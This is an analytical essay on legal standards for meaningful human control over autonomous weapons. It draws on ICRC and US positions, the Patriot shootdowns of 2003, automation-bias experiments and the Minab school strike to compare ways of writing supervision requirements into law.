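The US and ICRC positions are closer than they appear in public debate. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2023) treats legal duties as duties of people, not of weapons. A weapon therefore does not need to be able to make legal judgements, as long as the person using it makes them. She must not use it if she expects excessive civilian harm. Feasible precautions may include monitoring the weapon or setting it to deactivate after a certain time. On this view, a commander can meet her duties by making a reasonable judgement before activating the weapon, based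 on the information she has.

Article 36, the ICRC and the United States therefore all agree that the law addresses people, which settles who has to judge but not when. The treaty's wording gives the American view considerable support, because proportionality concerns the harm that people expect, and Article 57(2)(a) addresses those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC also describes proportionality as a forecast, and differs from the United States mainly over how good the forecast has to be.

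The ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Read literally, this would rule out every weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC sets a more moderate standard, asking users to account for reasonably foreseeable changes and to predict effects with reasonable certainty. In the earlier example of a loitering weapon, even good sensors left a 5 per cent chance of striking a protected vehicle if no enemy vehicles appeared. A commander who knew this could hardly call such a strike unforeseeable. But neither the ICRC nor the American manual gives a figure below which a user may disregard the risk.

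### Does the duty to cancel require a way to cancel?

If attackers must cancel an attack once they find that the target is protected, they seem to need a way to find this out and a way to stop the weapon. Article 57(2)(b) might then forbid any autonomous weapon that its user can neither watch nor recall.

The text does not go that far. The duty arises only when the problem "becomes apparent", and the customary version requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel the attack. Armies also lawfully fire shells that nobody can recall. If a gunner sees a bus approach the target while her shell is in the air, she does not break the rule by failing to stop the shell.

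A shell, however, may be in the air for only a minute. Suppose that civilians reach the target once an hour on average. The chance that any arrive during a one-minute flight is less than 2 per cent, but during a five-hour flight it is over 99 per cent. If armies could avoid the duty by choosing weapons that send back no information after launch, the duty would protect civilians least on long flights, when circumstances are most likely to change.

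The ICRC therefore wants weapons designed so that users can monitor them, intervene and deactivate them in time. Where this is not feasible, it says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), which brings together members of European national parliaments, is stricter. It says users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary, and that they can do this only if they can reasonably foresee how the system will react. On this view, intervention depends on predictability, because an operator who does not know what the weapon is about to do cannot tell when to stop it.

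The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe says human intervention could remedy mistakes made when a weapon is developed or activated. That is a good practical reason to keep a link to the weapon, but it does not establish that the law always requires one.

The duty to choose suitable means provides a firmer legal basis. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If two weapons would do the job and the army can recall only one of them, it may have to use that one. If the enemy jams every communications link and no alternative exists, the army may be excused from supervising the weapon, but whether using it is lawful then depends almost entirely on the judgement made before launch.

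Engineers could also program a weapon to break off an attack by itself, for example when its camera detects a red cross. The ICRC considers such features relevant when commanders choose between weapons, but does not accept that the features alone fulfil the duty to take precautions. They would not help with changes that sensors cannot detect, such as when a bus is no longer carrying soldiers.

### A convoy in a mountain pass

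*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) presents fictional military situations for governments to analyse. In one, the state of Alpha has spotted enemy trucks carrying munitions through a narrow mountain pass before dawn. Houses are scattered along the road, and villagers use it on foot and in light commercial vehicles. The convoy will soon reach a stretch where steep slopes hide it from aircraft overhead.

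In the harder variants, fog thickens, electronic interference cuts the data link, and only autonomous systems can attack the convoy once it reaches the hidden stretch. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what features or limits could keep the proportionality assessment valid until just before each strike. They deliberately leave the legal conclusions to their readers.

While the convoy is still visible, Alpha may be able to use a weapon that its operators can watch and redirect. The duty to take feasible precautions favours doing so. If Alpha let that opportunity pass, its later argument that supervision had become impossible would be weak.

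Alpha may have good reasons to let the opportunity pass. Suppose Alpha has counted the trucks into the hidden stretch, knows that nobody else is on that part of the road, and can confine the weapon to that stretch for ten minutes. A judgement made before activation could then be enough under both the American and the ICRC's readings. But if fog has prevented the count, a trader's van might trigger the weapon. The ICRC would regard the attack as indiscriminate if Alpha could reasonably expect that to happen. An American commander would have to decide whether she had done everything feasible to verify the target, and whether she could still direct the attack at the convoy.

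Jamming and time pressure can reduce what is feasible, and so how much checking and supervision Article 57 requires. But Article 51(4) has no exception for what is feasible. If Alpha cannot direct the weapon at the trucks or limit its effects, having no better weapon does not make the attack lawful.

### How human rights law changes the test

Under humanitarian law, soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants without showing that they had no alternative. Human rights law, which governs the use of force in policing, including during armed conflict, is stricter. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. The force must also be strictly proportionate to that purpose.

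The European Court of Human Rights applied these tests in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. Officials had told the soldiers at their briefing that the suspects would have a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. But the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and the car they had parked contained no bomb.

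By ten votes to nine, the Court found that the authorities had violated Article 2 in planning and controlling the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The Court also criticised the soldiers' automatic resort to lethal force, but did not find that the soldiers themselves had violated Article 2, because they honestly and with good reason believed what they had been told.

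The judgment permits decisions made in advance but requires them to allow for error. An autonomous weapon would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because its target profile turns an assumption made beforehand into a rule for firing. The case also shows the risk of relying on human presence alone, since the soldiers were close enough to see the suspects and still acted on the mistaken briefing.

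Absolute necessity also depends on what the targeted person is doing at that moment. An army may attack an enemy tank while its crew is asleep, but police may not shoot a sleeping suspect. A target profile can describe a tank, but not a type of person whom it is always necessary to kill. The ICRC therefore concludes in its August 2026 working paper that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law. Users of a system that shoots down drones over a city could decide more in advance, but they would still have to consider where the wreckage might fall.

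Musco Eklund found that the right to life adds requirements to meaningful human control. States have to express that control in national regulations. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe likewise calls for a legal framework that defines the limited circumstances in which states may use autonomous weapons. The right to life also requires states to investigate deaths effectively, among other procedural duties. Investigators would need to reconstruct what the weapon detected and why it fired. Such traceability does little to help a commander forecast an attack, but without it a state may be unable to account for a death.

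Musco Eklund adds the ability to assess which body of law applies, which can change while a weapon is in the air. Suppose an army launches one into a town during a battle, and it is still searching four hours later, after the fighting has moved on. The armed men in the streets may now be looters rather than enemy fighters, and soldiers have to arrest looters if they can. The weapon's sensors would register the same rifles and body heat in either case.

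## Limits set in advance compared with supervision during the attack

A person watching live video of that town might notice that the armed men were carrying televisions out of a shop, and stop the attack. Limits on targets, area and time protect civilians only to the extent that the forecast behind them is accurate. Supervision gives people a chance to intervene when the forecast is wrong, either because the surroundings have changed or because the weapon behaves unexpectedly.

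### What a supervisor needs

In Musco Eklund's summary of the ICRC's view, a supervisor monitors an autonomous weapon and can intervene. The supervisor needs a data link to change the weapon's targets or cancel the attack, and current information about the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact. The supervisor also needs enough time to choose between options that the system proposes, take back control or switch the weapon off before it fires. The weapon must also be able to stop, which a shell in flight cannot do.

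Jamming, speed and large numbers can each undermine all four conditions.

| Condition | Jamming | Speed | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Cuts the connection | The attack may end before a signal makes the round trip | Many weapons compete for the same bandwidth |
| Current information | The picture freezes at the last transmission | The scene changes before she has understood it | She can watch only a few video feeds at once |
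| Time to decide | Reconnecting uses up the time | She may have seconds or less | Alerts form a queue |
| A way to stop the weapon | The command never arrives | The command arrives after the warhead has fired | She stops one weapon while others strike |

Suppose one operator supervises 50 loitering weapons, each of which finds an object matching its target profile every ten minutes on average. She receives five alerts a minute but can review only two if each takes her 30 seconds. If the weapons strike unless she objects, three of every five alerts lead to strikes she hasn't reviewed. If they wait for her approval, the queue grows by three alerts a minute, and a target may have moved away by the time she reviews it.

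Supervision can also fail often even when each condition usually holds. Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 90 per cent of attacks, independently of the others. All four then hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of attacks. If the supervisor recognises half of the wrongful attacks she could stop, she prevents about a third of all wrongful attacks. In the earlier example of a loitering weapon with good sensors, used in an area with few civilians and no enemy vehicles, this would reduce the chance of hitting a protected vehicle from 5 per cent to a little over 3 per cent. Halving the search time would reduce it to 2.5 per cent without any data link.

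The conditions probably tend to fail together, because an enemy who attacks in large numbers is likely to jam communications as well. The supervisor could then intervene in more than 66 per cent of attacks overall, but not in the heaviest fighting. However, supervision allows a response to an unexpected column of refugees, which a time limit does not. Supervision also doesn't reduce the number of enemy vehicles the weapon finds, whereas a shorter search would.

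Engineers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does if its link to the supervisor fails. An enemy who jams the link defeats a weapon that is designed to stop and ends supervision of one that is designed to carry on. An army that wants the weapon to carry on therefore needs limits tight enough to make it safe without a supervisor. The usual alternative is for the weapon to deactivate or destroy itself, and governments in Geneva have negotiated over a clause that would require this.

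### "At all times" or in time

The strictest proposals require constant supervision. According to Musco Eklund, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents much of the developing world, wants autonomous weapons to remain under direct human control and supervision "at all times". iPRAW wants the operator to be able to override the system "at any point in time". Article 36 asks only that "timely intervention" be possible, and the ICRC asks only for enough time to intervene.

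Sweden's objection to rules that condemn long-accepted weapons applies most clearly to this strict wording. The BONUS shell would no longer meet the requirement once the crew fired it, and neither would many missiles. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues more generally that if a definition of meaningful human control excludes many long-accepted weapons, it must be that the definition does not capture what is new about autonomy.

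This is a good argument against "at all times", but long acceptance does not prove that people have enough control. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them. Many of the weapons Sweden wants to protect, like BONUS, are also acceptable mainly because they act briefly and in a small area, so they are a poor precedent for a weapon that searches for hours.

The flexible wording avoids Sweden's objection but does not specify what the intervention must be in time to prevent. The ICRC holds that, where feasible, the user should be able to cancel or change an attack until the moment the weapon carries it out. The US directive of 2012 defines a human-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A ship's gun could meet the American definition even if it wrongly fired on one aircraft before its operator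 stopped it from firing on a second, whereas under the ICRC's standard the operator should, where feasible, also have a chance to stop the first attack.

The word "timely" could also give makers an incentive to build weapons that strike faster. If a weapon strikes within two seconds of finding a target, its maker can argue that the demand doesn't apply because nobody could have intervened in time. This argument is reasonable for BONUS, since very little can change during its four-second search. It is unreasonable for a weapon that circles for five hours and then dives within two seconds, because its supervisor could have recalled it while it circled.

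### The Patriot shootdowns

All of these demands assume that a supervisor who can stop a wrongful attack will do so. The use of the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq tested this assumption.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. They launched a missile, killing both men in the aircraft.

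The British Ministry of Defence's official inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

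The board also criticised a limit set in advance, the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based these on the many types available worldwide, which made them very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, the same minute to decide and the same missing equipment.

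US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired on the Tornado in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew were therefore present, trained and following their instructions, and they still approved the wrong attack. Later in the campaign, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

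The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, explained why such errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements. An operator who rightly trusted the system about nearly every aircraft on the screen could therefore still be wrong to trust its missile warnings.

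An operator can work this out only if somebody tells her how the system fails. John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined the incidents at the request of a general worried about "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Crews practised routine drills, and the Army often gave the key positions to inexperienced people. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually turned the crew from operators into supervisors of an automatic system, but training and procedures had not changed to match. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much.

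Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system, excessive trust in it and poor awareness of the surroundings as separate failures, and the Patriot units had some of each.

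Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, and for software, displays and training to support it. However, the board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. A crew that pauses to question each alert will save some friendly aircraft but may let a real missile through.

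### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Accidents are poor evidence of how common it is, because nobody investigates the occasions when a supervisor corrects the machine. In experiments, researchers can count both the errors that supervisors miss and the ones they correct.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

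The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. The paper compares this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

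In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
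| Did not change answer after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice, if it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all rounds, including those with good advice, so the last row is a better guide to how often wrong advice misled people. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. By that measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public.

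Kahn and colleagues count the 44 or 45 per cent as "algorithm aversion", meaning unjustified distrust of a machine. This is probably a large overestimate. About half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Distrust of a system can be dangerous. More human control would not have helped the passengers of the Iranian airliner that the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. According to the same paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

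The cadet study suggests that training may help, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. Cadets also differed from the public in skill, motivation and the year they took the test. They were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for every difference between the public and people who chose a military career.

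The task was also easier than supervising a weapon would be. Participants formed their own view before seeing the machine's advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees an aircraft that the software has already labelled. They got advice in nearly every round, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

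That finding suggests that it is hard to combine a reliable weapon with an alert supervisor. A supervisor whose weapon is wrong once in 20 alerts will see mistakes every day and learn to look for them, while one whose weapon is wrong once in 5,000 may never see a mistake before a serious one occurs. Better sensors reduce the number of errors, but they probably also reduce the share of errors that the supervisor catches.

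### Whether explanations help

A system could explain each alert to help prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of research on automation bias, report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

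Neither of the aircraft experiments gave participants reasons for the advice, so they are only indirect evidence on this point. But the researchers told some participants that the system or analyst giving the advice had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that this was still in progress. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often after the first message, in 8.5 per cent of rounds compared with 4.6 per cent.

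The paper presents this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, the "tested" advice was no more likely to be right. The message made the cadets more willing to follow advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad, and an explanation could have the same effect.

Suppose a weapon raises 100 alerts, 90 of them for real targets and 10 for civilian vehicles. Without explanations, the supervisor approves 80 of the real targets and 5 of the civilian vehicles, so she makes 85 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, she approves 88 and 8, which makes 90 correct decisions. Her accuracy improves, but she also approves three more attacks on civilian vehicles, and an experiment that reported only accuracy would show the improvement without the additional attacks.

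An explanation is more useful if the supervisor can check it. If the software labels a lorry "Tank, 94 per cent", she learns only how confident it is. A picture with a box around the supposed gun barrel would let her see that it is a pipe. The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. If it had also shown how loosely the track matched the missiles Iraq had, the crew might have had a reason to wait, provided they could read it in the minute available.

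### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). People decided on the strike, and no autonomous weapon was involved. US staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps people prepare targets.

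As of September 2026, the United States had not published findings on the cause or publicly accepted responsibility. In March, the Pentagon announced a command investigation led by a general from outside the command responsible, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. Its report is not legally binding, and the White House dismissed it.

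The public's knowledge of AI's role therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials, who described an accumulation of small failures. The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images had shown building work and other changes for nearly a decade, and the school operated openly. After staff cuts, nobody from the teams that assess risks to civilians reviewed the site. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. That article and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* both relay a Bloomberg report, so they do not independently confirm each other.

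The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flawed intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users assume that it performs a check it was never built to perform. If so, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked. This is an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

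It is much less certain that AI caused the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds on average. Staff working at that pace with old intelligence and few civilian-harm specialists might have made the same mistake using paper files. Maven may have contributed mostly by making that pace possible.

Even so, the case is relevant to autonomous weapons because most of the usual obstacles to supervision were absent. The target was a fixed building whose use had changed years earlier, and no enemy jamming kept the staff from getting satellite images. People chose the target, approved it and used a precise missile. If the officials' account is accurate, they closely controlled where the missile landed but not whom it killed, because they did not know what they were attacking.

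The ability to recall the missiles would have helped only if someone had learned about the school while the missiles were in flight. A rule set in advance might have done more, for example a ban on striking any site until someone had examined recent imagery of it.

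## Ways to write the requirements into a legal standard

A rule that requires recent imagery is fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can check the date of a photograph. Rules about understanding and predictability are harder to write, and drafters also have to decide what happens when a weapon meets some requirements but not others. They could make every requirement compulsory, let some measures substitute for others, adopt an open standard, ban weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen and limit the rest, or set a strict default with agreed exceptions.

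Two hypothetical weapons, both built to destroy tanks, illustrate the differences. Weapon A recognises tanks with a neural network that did well in desert trials, but nobody can explain how the network works. The commander confines the weapon to one square kilometre of desert for five minutes, just after an observer has seen a group of enemy tanks and no civilians there. Weapon B attacks any object whose heat, height and width lie within fixed ranges, so its users know exactly what will trigger it. It searches 200 square kilometres of farmland for six hours, and some farm lorries fall within those ranges. Nobody can watch or recall either weapon after launch, and each destroys itself if it finds no target within its time limit.

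| Form | Weapon A | Weapon B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative list | Forbidden | Forbidden | Armies can meet it on paper |
| Interchangeable list | Allowed | Forbidden, unless its maker adds a cheap substitute | High marks on one item hide a gap in another |
| Open standard | Probably allowed | Allowed if senior officials approve | Each state reads it for itself |
| Ban plus limits | Depends on whether people must be able to explain its effects | Forbidden over farmland, perhaps allowed over empty desert | Nobody can measure the threshold |
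| Strict default with exceptions | Allowed only if it can strike nothing but the tanks the observer saw | Forbidden | Exceptions grow |

Humanitarian law applies to both weapons, whichever form of standard states choose. A commander who expects lorries on the roads may already break that law by launching weapon B. The main effect of a new standard would be that states settle more of the question in advance and leave less to her judgment.

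### Compulsory and interchangeable lists

If a legal standard makes a weapon meet every requirement on a list, Weapon A fails because nobody can supervise it. It also fails the understanding requirement if the drafters want people to know how the neural network works. Weapon B fails the requirements for supervision, limits and knowledge of the surroundings. This standard would also forbid the BONUS shell.

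An army can satisfy a list of requirements without gaining much control. Suppose the maker of weapon B adds a radio link and an operator, the army gives commanders a half-day course on the region, and someone draws a boundary around all 200 square kilometres. Officials could then tick every item. The result would resemble Article 36's fire-button example, or the newer version in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022), in which a person in a box presses yes or no whenever a screen suggests an action.

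Drafters could make compliance harder to fake by adding numerical limits, such as a maximum area of 10 square kilometres or a minimum of 30 seconds to consider each strike. Inspectors could check whether these limits were met, but the same limit would be too strict in some places and too lax in others, since 10 square kilometres is a small area at sea and a very large one in a town.

An interchangeable list of requirements sets an overall level of control and lets the army choose how to reach it. Suppose reviewers award up to three points each for limits, understanding of the weapon, knowledge of the surroundings and supervision, and the pass mark is six. Weapon A passes with seven points, three for limits, three for surroundings and one for understanding gained from its trials, even though it gets none for supervision. Weapon B fails with four points, three for understanding and one for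 surroundings.

The maker of weapon B could add the radio link and the operator. If reviewers award two points for supervision, B's score rises to six and it passes. But the enemy may jam the link for the whole flight, and the commander still knows no more about who will be on the roads.

If reviewers add up points, any measure can substitute for any other. If they multiplied the scores instead, a zero on any item would make the result zero, and the list would be close to cumulative again. It would make more sense to specify which measures can substitute for which. Tight limits on a weapon's use can make up for an incomplete understanding of it, as in the desert box, but a thorough understanding of the weapon cannot make up for not knowing who is in the area.

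### The open standard in directive 3000.09

The United States has used an open standard since 2012. The current version of the Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clarify the phrase.

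Other parts of the directive are more specific. For example, it calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but only as far as is "appropriate" given the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Reviewers could argue that they need little explanation of weapon A because an error in an empty square kilometre would do little harm. The directive thus seems to allow tight limits to replace some understanding.

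The directive could also allow weapon B. It sets no maximum time or area. The limits on both only have to match the commander's intentions, and this commander intends six hours over 200 square kilometres.

Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials, three of whom must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If the tanks in the desert count as such a group, weapon A might be exempt even though nobody can explain how it works.

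An example in Just Security shows how unclear this category is. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If it may, a person's decision to attack one formation has become permission to search an area.

The exemption also depends on intended use, because it covers semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but their operators have a human make the final decision to attack. An army could therefore field a weapon as semi-autonomous and later remove the human decision. The directive would require a review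 at that point, but outsiders might never learn of the change.

Even within the Pentagon, people describe the standard differently. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not require this, and its approval process exists largely for weapons that attack without a further human decision. The US military had revised its targeting doctrine that April, and the new version describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Practice could therefore change a great deal without any change to the directive's wording.

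According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations of human control. A joint force could use the same weapon under all three.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and called for yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon what it would do to reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

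Although the memorandum loosens some rules, it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would exclude weapon A, because nobody can monitor it. The requirement might not cover weapon B, because a few fixed thresholds for heat and size may not count as AI.

Members of Congress want to turn the open standard into something closer to a cumulative list. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that keeps the phrase about human judgement but spells out what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and it must have fail-safes, supply monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. Both invented weapons would fail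 these requirements. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Whether imprecision helps

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" has advantages. States that disagree about details can accept the same phrase and adapt its meaning as technology changes. Musco Eklund cites Crootof's essay for the point that wide agreement has a "legislative cost", because the concept has proved difficult to define. Musco Eklund gives this drawback more weight, concluding that the phrase was too undefined to base a regulation on.

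Crootof's argument is strongest at the start of a negotiation, when states need a phrase that commits them to little. Musco Eklund's objection matters more once an engineer or a commander has to follow the rule.

Vague terms often work well in national law because courts apply them to one case after another. After a century of judgments, "reasonable care" has a fairly definite meaning for drivers. But courts rarely rule on whether a weapon allows enough human control, and the Pentagon does not publish its reviews, so "appropriate levels of human judgment" has gained little public meaning in 14 years. A vague standard would be easier to defend if states also created a body to interpret it and published its decisions.

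Without such a body, armed forces define the phrase through what they do. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found in a 2021 study that air defence practice had already lowered the standard of human control that states accept. Kakko cites them for the observation that crews of missile-defence systems already work much like the person in the box. The Patriot crews in Iraq, who had about a minute to decide and were told to trust the system, worked this way.

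A state could therefore defend weapon B by saying that its operator has as much control as an air defence crew. The comparison is weak, because air defence weapons mostly attack missiles and aircraft close to whatever they protect, while weapon B searches farmland for anything warm of the right size. But under an open standard, critics have no text to cite in reply. Air defence practice also complicates stricter rules, because drafters who want to exempt it have to decide whether they are exempting real supervision or an operator who only presses a button.

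### A ban on unforeseeable weapons and limits on the rest

The ICRC's two-tier proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee, and would limit how armies use the rest.

Whether weapon A would be banned depends on the wording of the ban. Under the 2021 version, people must be able to explain a weapon's effects. If "explain" means saying why the network selected a particular object, A is illegal everywhere. The ban that the ICRC supported in August 2026 applies where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires, and the draft text deals with explainability separately. Over one empty square kilometre, people can anticipate even A's worst possible effects, so A could be allowed under that ban. It would still have to meet the ICRC's other conditions, including supervision where feasible.

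A ban on unpredictable designs would probably not cover Weapon B, since its users know what triggers it. Any restriction would then have to come from the second tier. Weapon B should fail that tier over farmland, because the commander cannot be reasonably certain that every strike will be lawful, but it might be acceptable over uninhabited desert. However, the proposal sets no maximum area or duration, so an army could claim that six hours is already a limit.

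The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply for a similar reason. Suppose weapon A mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks in the desert and 20 per cent in towns. To decide whether it belongs to a banned class, an inspector needs to know where armies will use it and what error rate is acceptable there. Even then, it takes a great many trials to prove that the rate is low. A manufacturer could also say the weapon is intended for the desert, pass the test and sell it to an army that fights in towns.

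Drafters could reduce this risk by limiting approval to the tested conditions, so that using weapon A in a town would require a new review. The ban would then be easier to apply, but its effect would depend on the honesty of the user's own reviewers.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

The ICRC's proposal would let an army use a weapon that neither ban covers, as long as the army respects the limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would reverse this default by requiring a person to choose each target unless states have agreed on an exception.

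Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, think human control must let a person step in when a machine fails, keep someone criminally responsible for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They reject uniform rules because such rules tend to be too loose or too strict. For example, the Dutch government accepted that control at the planning stage is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this can work when the target is a known building, but that it gives a state no way to fulfil its duty to protect civilians once a loitering weapon is in the air. But a rule against all autonomy would forbid systems that shoot down incoming rockets.

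Their alternative uses five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Targets that people chose during planning; people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
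| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not allowed |
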